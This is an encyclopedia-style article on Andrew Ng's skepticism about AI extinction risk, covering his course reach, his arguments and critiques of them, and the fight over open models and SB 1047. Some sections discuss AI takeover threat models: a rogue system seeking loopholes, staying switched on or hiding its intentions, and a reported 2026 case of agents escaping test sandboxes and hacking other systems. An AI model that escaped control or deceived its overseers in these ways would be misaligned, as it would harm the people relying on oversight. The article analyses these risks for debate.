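# Andrew Ng's influence on skepticism about AI extinction risk among machine learning practitioners

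## Andrew Ng, his courses and his audience

Andrew Ng (born 1976) is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has taught machine learning online to several million people. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2015, Ng has told engineers and students that he sees no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. In September 2026, he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk from AI were "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

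Many practitioners, meaning the engineers, researchers and students who build or study machine learning systems, share Ng's doubts about extinction risk, and many of them took his courses. This doesn't show that the courses caused the doubts. Influence is how far a message changes what people believe or do, compared with what they would have believed or done without it. Counts of learners, subscribers and followers measure at best reach, the number of people who receive the message, and some of them measure it badly.

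### Career

Ng joined Stanford University's faculty in 2002 and later directed its AI laboratory. His machine learning course there, CS229, became one of the largest classes on campus, with more than 1,000 students in some years. In 2011 and 2012 he was the founding lead of Google Brain, a project that trained neural networks on Google's computing infrastructure. In its best-known experiment, a network running on 16,000 processor cores learned to recognize cats from unlabeled YouTube videos.

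Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu from May 2014 to April 2017, according to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). He led a team of 1,300 people there, according to the biography on his website. Engineers who hear his opinions about what AI systems can do are therefore hearing from someone who ran research at two of the largest companies in the field.

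### The 2011 class and what grew from it

Stanford put recordings of CS229 online for free in 2008. This was the full university course, and Stanford Engineering Everywhere's *CS229* page lists the prerequisites as basic probability, linear algebra and enough computer science to write a non-trivial program. In October 2011 Ng opened a more applied version to anyone online, and over 100,000 people registered, about as many as the campus course would enroll in a century at its largest class size.

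Ng's machine learning course was one of three free online courses that Stanford opened in 2011. In *Origins of the Modern MOOC (xMOOC)*, Ng and his colleague Jennifer Widom, who taught the databases course, write that each drew about 100,000 signups or more. (A MOOC is a massive open online course.) Learners watched lectures, did computer-graded homework, and received a "Statement of Accomplishment" if they passed. In January 2012, Ng and another Stanford computer scientist, Daphne Koller, founded Coursera to offer similar courses from many universities.

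Timing largely explains why so many engineers came to machine learning through Ng. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and companies soon wanted more people with these skills than universities were producing. Ng's class was free, and a working programmer could finish it in the evenings. In 2020 it was still Coursera's most popular course, and the introductory neural networks course from DeepLearning.AI, which Ng founded in June 2017, ranked sixth.

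DeepLearning.AI now offers more than 150 programs, from one-hour courses to professional certificates, according to the *Courses* page of Andrew Ng's website. Ng's courses have changed with the field. Students in 2011 learned how learning algorithms work, but today they may well start with how to write instructions for a chatbot or direct software agents that run on someone else's model. Several of the newer courses cover products made by Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive has publicly warned of the risk of extinction from AI.

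### Four channels and their audiences

Ng reaches people through technical courses, non-technical courses, a newsletter and social media. These audiences overlap, but they differ in how many practitioners they include and how much they hear about extinction risk.

The best figures are for the technical courses, though they come from Ng and his companies. His courses page says that more than seven million people have learned AI from him, while the undated biography on the same site says over eight million. The two totals may come from different dates or definitions, and the lower one is safer to use. DeepLearning.AI's year-end letter, *Thank You for Learning With Us This Year* (2025), reports that more than 1.2 million learners enrolled in 2025. Over 300,000 of them took *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*. A beginners' Python programming course was also in the top five, which suggests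 that a fair share of this audience are not yet practitioners.

"AI for Everyone" (2019) and "Generative AI for Everyone" (2023) require no programming. They explain what AI can and cannot do to managers, office workers and anyone else who is curious. The older course is still popular. In Coursera's 2025 figures, reproduced by Library Learning Space (2025), it appears second in the list of most popular courses from industry partners, alongside introductions from Google and IBM. Its learners are counted among the millions Ng has taught, but most of them will never train a model, so that total overstates how many practitioners he has taught.

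*The Batch* is DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter, and Ng usually opens it with a letter. The letters cover product development, careers and policy. In one from June 2026, he criticized the power of the US government and Anthropic to restrict access to the most advanced models. The publisher describes *The Batch* as the largest weekly newsletter on AI, a claim that doesn't include a subscriber count. The figure of seven million in the company's publicity counts learners, not newsletter subscribers.

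Ng also posts on X and LinkedIn, often using the text of the same letters. His readers there include journalists, investors and legislators as well as engineers. Follower counts are the least precise of these measures of his audience, because the platforms show a post to only some followers and to many people who do not follow him.

Most of what Ng writes about extinction risk appears in his letters and posts, so someone could spend ten weeks learning gradient descent from him without hearing about it. The number of learners who encountered his view through a course is therefore certainly smaller than the full seven million.

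### Enrollments, people and completions

An enrollment is one person signing up for one course, so someone who signs up for a series of five courses counts as five enrollments, even if they don't finish any of the courses. Enrollment counts can therefore be much higher than counts of people. In 2025 Coursera gained 22 million new learners and recorded 150,000 enrollments on a typical day, or about 55 million a year, though some of those enrollments came from existing members. Companies can also use these terms loosely. In its letter, DeepLearning.AI thanks the "millions" who enrolled in 2025, and a few lines later gives the figure of 1.2 million.

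Even fewer people complete the courses. Stanford issued a little over 40,000 statements of accomplishment for its three courses in 2011, roughly one for every seven or eight signups, and later research on MOOCs found that completion rates were usually around 10%.

The other 90% may still have learned something. Researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied their universities' online courses and found that almost half of registrants did not want a certificate or were unsure whether they did (Harvard University, 2015). An engineer who needs one technique can watch two lectures and leave satisfied. The researchers therefore switched from counting everyone who had registered to counting people who had at least logged into the course. They also found that in some cases as many as 39% of learners were teachers, who can pass on what they hear to classes that no platform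 counts. None of these were Ng's courses, but the same uncertainties apply to his totals, so registrations overstate the number of people who listened to him and completions understate it.

### How many practitioners used Coursera

Better evidence comes from asking practitioners where they learned. Kaggle, a Google-owned website that runs data science competitions, surveyed 19,717 data professionals around the world in October 2019. Of those, 44% had taken data science courses on Coursera, according to Business Over Broadway (2020). Kaggle's own courses came next with 25%, then the course marketplace Udemy with 24%.

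Two years later, more than 25,000 people answered the survey. Kaggle's *State of Machine Learning and Data Science 2021* (2021) covers only the 14% who worked as data scientists, and Coursera was still their most popular source of continuing education. More than half were between 22 and 34. Slightly more than 55% had under three years' experience of machine learning, so most of them entered the field after Ng's class had been its standard introduction for seven years.

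Kaggle asked respondents about the platform but not who taught them. Ng's class was the most popular on Coursera in both 2019 and 2020, so a large part of the 44% had probably taken it, but nobody can calculate the share. The sample also favors the kind of student Ng attracts. People who answer a Kaggle survey already like to learn online, and almost a quarter of the data scientists in the 2021 survey lived in India, against 12% in the United States. Researchers with doctorates at the leading AI companies are a different population. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover engineers who have entered AI since late 2022.

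### Business interests

Ng earns his living from the spread of AI. He chairs Coursera and runs DeepLearning.AI. Since January 2018 he has been managing general partner of AI Fund, a venture studio that helps entrepreneurs start AI companies. AI Fund began with $175 million and closed a new fund of $190 million in 2025. Ng is also executive chairman of LandingAI, which sells software for analyzing images, and managing partner of AI Aspire, an advisory firm started in July 2025. He joined Amazon's board in April 2024. According to Coursera's biography of him, he also sits on the boards of several private AI companies.

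Ng's newest company is LearnVector, which he founded in 2026 to build AI tutors for adults. Coursera invested $100 million for a third of the shares, valuing the company at about $300 million. Because Ng chairs Coursera and is chief executive of LearnVector, Coursera handled the deal as a related-party transaction, its chief executive Greg Hart told Axios for *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026). A committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the deal, according to Training Industry (2026). LearnVector's first products are due in early 2027. They will run on models from several outside suppliers, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Coursera, which counts more than 300 million learners including those of Udemy, which it has absorbed, may distribute them.

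Businesses of this sort gain when good models are cheap and easy to obtain, and they stand to lose from rules that make models costlier to develop or release. That is a reason to check Ng's arguments carefully, but a poor reason to dismiss them. He already held his view in 2015, before he had founded any of these companies except Coursera, although he was working for Baidu at the time and so had an interest in the question. His interests also don't all favor the same side, since Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If motives count against one side of this dispute, they also count against the other, and Ng has questioned the motives of those who warn of catastrophe. He told Bloomberg TV, as Constantin reported, that the AI industry stokes fear of catastrophe to win publicity and shape regulation.

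### The warnings that Ng answers

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader and also covers other permanent catastrophes, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. People often use the two terms interchangeably in public debate, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

Most of the concern centers on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could resist correction and escape human control. According to Constantin, the EU's AI Act includes similar risks in its list of systemic risks, such as control problems caused by poor alignment with human intent and models that copy themselves. Many extinction scenarios also assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ng defines as AI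 that can do any intellectual task a human can.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. This raises a separate difficulty, because anyone can then run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The same freedom lets a student or a small company build on the model without asking permission, which is why Ng cares about it so much.

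On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. In its one sentence, the signatories say that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and they group this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format, hoping it would attract broader agreement than a long letter. A longer letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments had appeared two months earlier.

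The signatories drew more notice than the wording. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and more than 100 professors of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had worked with Ng earlier in their careers.

The short sentence doesn't estimate how likely extinction is or explain how AI would cause it, so people with very different fears could sign it, and skeptics had no particular argument to refute. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. Other critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several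 risks at once.

Before the statement, Ng could treat fear of extinction as something that came mostly from outside machine learning. That became harder once some of the most respected people in his field had signed the statement. Over the following months, he wrote about the subject at greater length than he ever had.

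## What Ng tells learners about extinction risk

Ng's case against extinction risk has two parts. In 2015 he argued that the danger was too distant for anyone to work on usefully. In 2023, after many of his peers had signed the Statement on AI Risk, he added that nobody could tell him how the extinction would happen. Learners encounter the first part mainly in "AI for Everyone" and the second in "Generative AI for Everyone" and *The Batch*.

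### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people may settle Mars in a few hundred years, and the colony may become crowded and polluted, but nobody can do anything productive about that today. OphilaDros quoted the remarks at length in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, posted on a forum where people worried about "unfriendly AI", or UFAI.

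One of the careful replies there pointed out that Ng had run several questions together, including whether dangerous AI is close and whether machines will turn evil as they do in films. The people he was answering mostly said that nobody knew how close it was, and that this was a reason not to count on having plenty of time. The same commenter thought Ng's real objection was that he saw no open problem a researcher could make progress on.

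Ng repeated the comparison at Stanford's business school in 2017, where, according to Lynch (2017), he said there was "no clear path" to sentient AI. The essay *ASI existential risk* later quoted the comparison among prominent dismissals of the whole subject.

"AI for Everyone" contains the same argument without the Mars comparison. In the first week of the 2019 version, according to a learner's transcript, Ng distinguishes narrow AI, which does one thing such as filtering spam, from AGI. He sees "tons of progress" in narrow AI and almost none in AGI. He says people confuse the two, which leads to "irrational fears" of evil robots.

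He returns to the subject in week four, in a seven-minute lecture called "A realistic view of AI". There he proposes a "Goldilocks rule" that people should be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about what AI can do. Ng's optimists expect superintelligence soon and want to spend heavily on defending against killer robots, while his pessimists expect another AI winter, a collapse in funding when AI falls short of expectations. He doesn't object to a few studies of the distant future, but says that society shouldn't put too many resources into a danger that may be many decades or hundreds of years away. He then asks learners to tell their friends about the rule.

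This classification is odd because it treats a fear about safety as a mistake about capability. Someone who thinks AI will become very powerful and that this could end badly counts as too optimistic. The lecture gives managers a reason to doubt that powerful AI is near, but no way to think about what would happen if it were.

### "Will AI kill us all?"

A week after the Statement on AI Risk appeared, Ng answered it in a letter to readers of *The Batch* titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He listed risks he did accept, such as bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power. He also recommended several critics of the extinction warnings, including the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who had described a "large, quiet majority" of AI developers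 who didn't share the fear. But Ng said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back.

Ng published his report in the Halloween issue that October, under the title *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he had consulted worried that someone might use AI to build a bioweapon, or that AI might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe everyone out. In the same letter, he claimed that fear of extinction serves commercial interests and puts students off AI.

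Ng also makes this argument in the course *Generative AI for Everyone*, in a 12-minute video called "Concerns about AI" in the third and last week. He discusses bias first, then jobs, then what he calls perhaps the biggest anxiety, whether AI will kill us all. He grants that AI has already done serious damage: self-driving cars have killed people, and an automated trading program set off a stock market crash in 2010. But he doesn't see how it could lead to extinction, and he repeats the point about proving a negative. He also reassures learners that humanity has long controlled things more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states, and that aircraft became safe even though nobody can fully control them. He adds that AI will help people deal with climate change, pandemics and asteroids.

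Ng tells learners twice that there are different views on the question, but this caveat can get lost. In *Generative AI for Everyone*, a set of notes on the course, sumitkant (2024) reduced the passage to a few lines: the arguments are not concrete, people fly despite turbulence, and AI will help with real risks. The notes don't mention that anyone disagrees.

Ng's machine learning course has a required lecture on AGI, which he presents as one of the most inspiring dreams in the field. He explains that artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones and that nobody understands how the brain works, so copying it is an unpromising route. He then describes experiments in which scientists rewired animals' brains and the part that normally handles sound learned to see. He says much of intelligence may come from a handful of learning algorithms that somebody, perhaps one of his students, will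 eventually find. The lecture contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. Engineers who take the course hear that AGI may be decades or centuries away, but not the conclusion about safety that Ng draws from this elsewhere.

### How far away AGI is

Ng's timeline has become shorter. In 2015 he put evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. In his 2019 course he said AGI was decades, hundreds or even thousands of years away. He revised the lecture after ChatGPT, and in DeepLearning.AI's newer recording he no longer mentions thousands of years. He now sees "tiny baby steps" toward AGI, which may take decades or "maybe even hundreds of years". Another letter, *AGI Progress Report*, describes a year of exciting progress in what might be a 50- or 100-year journey. By February 2026 he was telling Fast Company that AGI was closer than before, "yet many decades away", as reported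 in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026).

That is somewhat later than most experts expect. PYMNTS also cited an October 2025 study in which AI experts gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

Ng has a demanding definition of AGI, under which a machine must be able, for example, to learn to drive a truck and to write a doctoral thesis. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), he proposed a test in which a judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does as well as a skilled human. He wants the test because he thinks companies claim to be near AGI by loosening the definition.

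This is a sensible complaint about marketing, but it doesn't help much with safety, since a system could be dangerous long before it could drive a truck. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that AI would only need to match the best humans at AI research. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies nonstop, and they might get from human level to far beyond it in months. People do AI research at a computer, so a machine might reach Bengio's threshold before it passed Ng's test.

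The possibility that superintelligence is far off is a weaker reason for calm than the Mars comparison makes it seem. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reply to another skeptic, Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers, found that 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and concluded that few of them saw a threat. Russell had given that answer himself. He and Dafoe replied that by the same logic people should ignore climate change. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

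Russell responded to Ng's Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that companies and governments were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Bengio adds that laws and treaties can take decades to put in place, and that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including him, expected its abilities to be decades away. Both points matter a good deal over the "many decades" Ng now gives as his horizon, though they would hardly matter over a thousand years. Ng's other claim from 2015, that there was nothing productive to work on, is harder to defend now. Researchers can study unwanted goals and deception in existing systems, and Bengio notes that they have already found evidence of both.

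### "It could happen"

Ng's demand for a concrete scenario is fair, and some warnings don't meet it. Bengio offers a general mechanism rather than a scenario. Developers can't write down everything an AI must not do, so they give it a goal and an approximate description of what is unacceptable. This works when the goal is easy to reach within those limits. When it is hard, the system has to search for a way to reach it, much as lawyers search for ways to make money within the letter of the law, and it is likely to find a loophole that nobody intended. Staying switched on and gaining more control also help with almost any goal. An AI could do all this without being evil or sentient, and evil or sentient AI is what Ng was denying in 2015 and 2017.

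Bengio's main candidate for how such a system could kill everyone is a bioweapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once. Human attackers hold back partly because a pathogen might kill them too, but an AI would not face that risk. Ng addressed bioweapons in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in December 2023. He wrote that a chatbot can tell you how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still really hard. Making and spreading a pathogen likewise takes difficult laboratory work, he argued, and most of the biologists he had asked agreed. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before terrorists could make new diseases. His argument is reasonable for terrorists with few resources, but it is less reassuring for an AI that can do the research itself, or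 one that a well-equipped company uses in its laboratories.

The scenarios are more specific than "it could happen", but they don't come with reliable probabilities. Ng is right that nobody can prove AI won't cause extinction. He and Bengio disagree about what to do without that proof. Bengio thinks that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about, and he notes that nobody has shown how to control a system smarter than its makers. Ng's comparison to aliens doesn't quite fit, because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI and no one is doing that to bring aliens here.

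### Corporations, aircraft and asteroids

Societies do control corporations, which are more powerful than any individual, but often only after the harm is done. Bengio cites fossil fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and describes lawmakers as constantly patching the law after companies find a way around it. He doubts that people would get many chances to patch it against something smarter than the best legal team. Corporations also consist of people, who need a living world like everyone else.

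Aviation raises the same problem more sharply. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, which they could do because no crash threatened humanity as a whole. Dafoe and Russell say the danger of AI comes from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. The best defense of Ng's comparison is probably that small failures will come first and engineers will learn from them, as they are doing now. This defense works if the early failures resemble the fatal one, but a system that had learned to hide its intentions might not produce any similar failures beforehand.

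AI may well lower other risks. Dafoe and Russell, replying to Etzioni, thought this was beside the point, since nobody tells nuclear engineers to stop analyzing meltdowns because electricity is useful. Ng's argument is a little better than Etzioni's because it addresses the balance of risks. He says that AI raises humanity's overall odds of surviving the next thousand years. To support that claim, he needs an estimate of how much risk AI adds, and he tried to produce one in his Senate statement.

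### One in ten million

Ng's method was to list the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. For an AI takeover that kills everyone within the next 100 years he gave three steps:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and, deliberately or by accident, picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Asked to cut carbon emissions, for example, it decides to remove the people. Ng put this at less than 1 in 1,000.
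2. Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000,000 per century. Ng noted that at that rate, the expected wait for extinction from this cause would be about a billion years. He called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of the method, with "debatable assumptions", but also said he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

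Other skeptics reason similarly. An essay in Noema describes "multiple natural checkpoints" at which researchers could reduce the danger before a rogue AI succeeded. Splitting the problem into steps can show where two people disagree. But multiplying the steps' probabilities is only valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The chance of A, B and C all happening is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

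This matters most in the second step. Ng's 1 in 100 figure rests on society's growing ability to identify AI risks in general. But if one leading system goes rogue because of a flaw in its training, rival companies' systems may well have the same flaw, since they are trained with similar methods and data. Those systems would then be poor at guarding against it. Only the first row of the table is Ng's. The other figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

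| Assumption | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Rival systems share the flaw | 1/1,000 | 1/2 | 1/100 | 1 in 200,000 |
| They also help the rogue system gain the means | 1/1,000 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The first step is also ten times likelier | 1/100 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1 in 2,000 |

Even a one in five chance that the flaw is shared raises step two to 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/100, or about 11%, which makes the final result nearly eleven times Ng's. With a world population of eight billion, Ng's figure works out to an average of 800 deaths over the century, and the figure in the last row to four million.

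Uncertainty about the figures also raises the estimate. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposes averaging the product over a range of values, for instance from a poll of experts. Suppose nine of ten experts agree with Ng and the tenth gives 1/10, 1/2 and 1/5, which multiply to 1 in 100. The average of the ten results is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the tenth expert. Ng would object to this method, since he told the senators that people overestimate vivid, unlikely disasters and that assessing the risk should involve more than averaging opinions. He has a point, but his own three numbers are also opinions.

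Some considerations also support Ng. A system that goes rogue early may be clumsy and easy to catch, and killing everyone may involve more obstacles than his third step suggests. But he estimated only one scenario. The total risk would also include others, such as deliberate misuse, and the calculation leaves out catastrophes that some people survive.

### Agents that left their test environments

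Some evidence on the first step has emerged since Ng made his estimate. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Ng's main reason for estimating 1 in 1,000 was that advanced AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The incidents weaken that reason, because a system can know a rule and still break it while pursuing a task.

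They don't refute the number. Ng's first step requires a leading system both to act against its developers' wishes and to adopt a goal that involves killing everyone. The first has now happened in a minor form, but breaking into a computer is still very far from the second, so the low estimate has to depend almost entirely on the second being unlikely. It also has to hold for every leading system for 100 years. If companies build ten of these a year, another illustrative figure, there will be 1,000 of them, and each can have only about a one in a million chance of taking that step.

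The incidents offer Ng a little support on step two, since people did find out. His argument needs them to find out in time.

### What Ng conceded and what changed

Ng's position is more qualified than his slogans. He accepts that many of those who worry are sincere and that he can't prove them wrong. In the Senate statement he acknowledged that a hostile state with advanced AI could overwhelm a weaker target such as a regional bank. He also asked Congress to fund government agencies to describe realistic catastrophe scenarios, including AI takeover, and estimate the chance of each. Bengio wants more money for the same kind of work, but he expects it to confirm that the danger is serious, while Ng expects it to rule out most of the worries.

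Ng's conclusion about extinction risk stayed the same between 2015 and 2026, but his reasons changed. He first discussed machines that turn evil or become sentient. By the end of 2023 he was discussing misaligned systems that do harm by accident, which is much closer to what safety researchers fear. His estimate of the time until AGI fell from as much as thousands of years to "many decades", but he hasn't published a new version of the Senate estimate that reflects this change.

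## Ng, Yann LeCun and the campaign for open models

Since 2023, Ng has made much of his commentary on extinction risk in disputes over regulation. He believes fear of extinction leads to laws that would make it hard to publish open models. His most prominent ally on this is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs the startup AMI Labs.

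### Against the pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. Ng and LeCun answered on April 7 in an online discussion. Ng's company advertised the discussion to its learners in a forum post, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Thousands of people watched on YouTube, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

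A transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, shows how much they agreed. LeCun called the proposed pause "a new wave of obscurantism" and said governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Ng's objections were more practical. He didn't think competing labs and countries would stop voluntarily, and he thought a pause imposed by law would be "terrible innovation policy". He also doubted that six months would matter much when AGI might take 50 years. He said he would rather see more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding.

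One of Ng's arguments that day fits badly with his later campaign for open models. Nobody can shut off a pathogen once it has escaped, he said, but governments can make companies shut down their servers, which he called "another strong defense". This works for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ng could reply that today's open models aren't dangerous enough to need shutting down, but that is a different argument, and it gets weaker as the models improve.

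### LeCun's different reasons

LeCun bases his argument mainly on how engineers will design AI. He said in the discussion that future systems would not follow ChatGPT's blueprint and would be much easier to control, so the remaining task would be to give them good objectives. He thought it very unlikely that people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be smart enough to do this. He also argued that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that engineers have no reason to build this desire into a machine. He said there was "no question" that AI would match human intelligence within a few decades. But until someone has a blueprint for such a system, he said, working on its safety is like designing seatbelts before the car exists.

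Ng relied more on the argument that the scenario was implausible. He said an escaped AI would have to outsmart billions of people who don't want it to hurt them, and he didn't expect that for decades or perhaps centuries.

Ng's argument weakens as AI becomes more capable, whereas LeCun's could still hold for superintelligent AI, as long as its builders have switched to designs whose objectives they can specify reliably. LeCun thinks superintelligence can't be reached with anything like today's language models, but if it is, his argument gives little reassurance. The kind of harm Bengio describes also doesn't require an AI to have any wish to dominate.

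LeCun, who regards language models as a dead end, has since left Meta to develop "world models", systems that learn how the world behaves so that they can predict what will happen next (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed that year's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments with holes in them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). That explains how the agents got out but not why they did, which is the part that worries safety researchers.

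Later that month in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI improves gradually in many separate areas, so an all-powerful system couldn't appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also said that AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, and Bengio fears systems that can do AI research.

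### Mozilla's statement and SB 1047

Ng and LeCun both signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, which has 1,821 signatures. The statement acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It doesn't mention extinction. The signatories include Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who are known for exposing bias in facial recognition, and the statement says that signatories disagree about how developers should release open models. Signing it is therefore evidence of support for openness, but not of any particular view on extinction risk.

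Ng and LeCun opposed California's SB 1047 separately. Under this 2024 bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to assess the models' safety and be able to shut them down. They could also have been liable if someone used a model to cause a disaster, such as one causing $500 million in damage. LeCun was one of 228 people who signed an open letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Ng did not sign the letter but campaigned against the bill in *The Batch*.

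In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He concluded that governments should regulate applications, such as medical devices, and not the underlying technology. The analogy works for misuse, where a person decides what the model is for, but less well for loss of control, where the danger comes from what the model itself does, whatever product it is part of.

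His next letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, was about the risks to individual developers. They would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, what serious harms their model might cause, although leading researchers don't agree on this. They could face fines or jail, or a jury might decide years later that their precautions had been unreasonable. A new five-member board could change the rules and would be a target for lobbyists. In August, legislators removed the perjury penalty and the proposed regulatory division, which made some of the letter out of date.

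Ng ended both letters by asking readers to speak out against the bill, and in the second he also invited them to read the bill and judge for themselves. At least one reader started a petition, *Protect Open Source AI Innovation*, with a note that it was based on Ng's views.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. "We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, where he thanked LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others. He warned that people would keep using "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence to pass bad laws. He hadn't mentioned extinction in either letter asking developers to act. Opposition to the bill is a poor measure of skepticism about extinction risk, because an engineer could have joined the campaign over the perjury clause while believing that the risk was serious.

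### Who gains from fear

In October 2023, Ng drew wide attention by telling the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want open-source rivals. He called the resulting proposals to license AI "massively, colossally dumb". Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from "some startup in a garage". Hinton accused Ng of alleging a big-tech conspiracy and offered himself as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) covered the exchange.

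Hinton's reply is a good answer to the claim that everyone who warns of extinction is serving a company. Ng made a narrower, more considered claim in his Senate statement that December, that some of the people who warn are sincere but many have something to gain. He said large companies could use licensing and reporting rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them, nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals could earn speaking fees.

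In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, Ng suggested further reasons why people might exaggerate AI's dangers. A technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable to investors, he wrote, and a company can present itself as the safe alternative to its dangerous rivals. He also described how people might drift into alarmism by giving a mild warning, getting attention for it, giving a stronger one, and then feeling they have to stay consistent. This is plausible, but a skeptic with a large following gets attention for being skeptical and may feel the same pressure to be consistent.

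In August 2026, Ng shared a stage with Hinton and Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet image collection. Ng said that leading labs were stoking fear in order to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", according to Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. Hinton was also suspicious of the industry, but he said that all industries want to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did, and that AI companies had spent heavily to persuade people that regulation is a brake. He compared developing AI to the accelerator and regulation to the steering wheel.

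Li thought the choice between open and closed models was a false one. She pointed out that physicists publish most of their research on nuclear physics while governments tightly control uranium. Her example suggests a compromise in which scientists share their methods but some model weights stay private. That compromise would not satisfy Ng if small developers needed the restricted weights.

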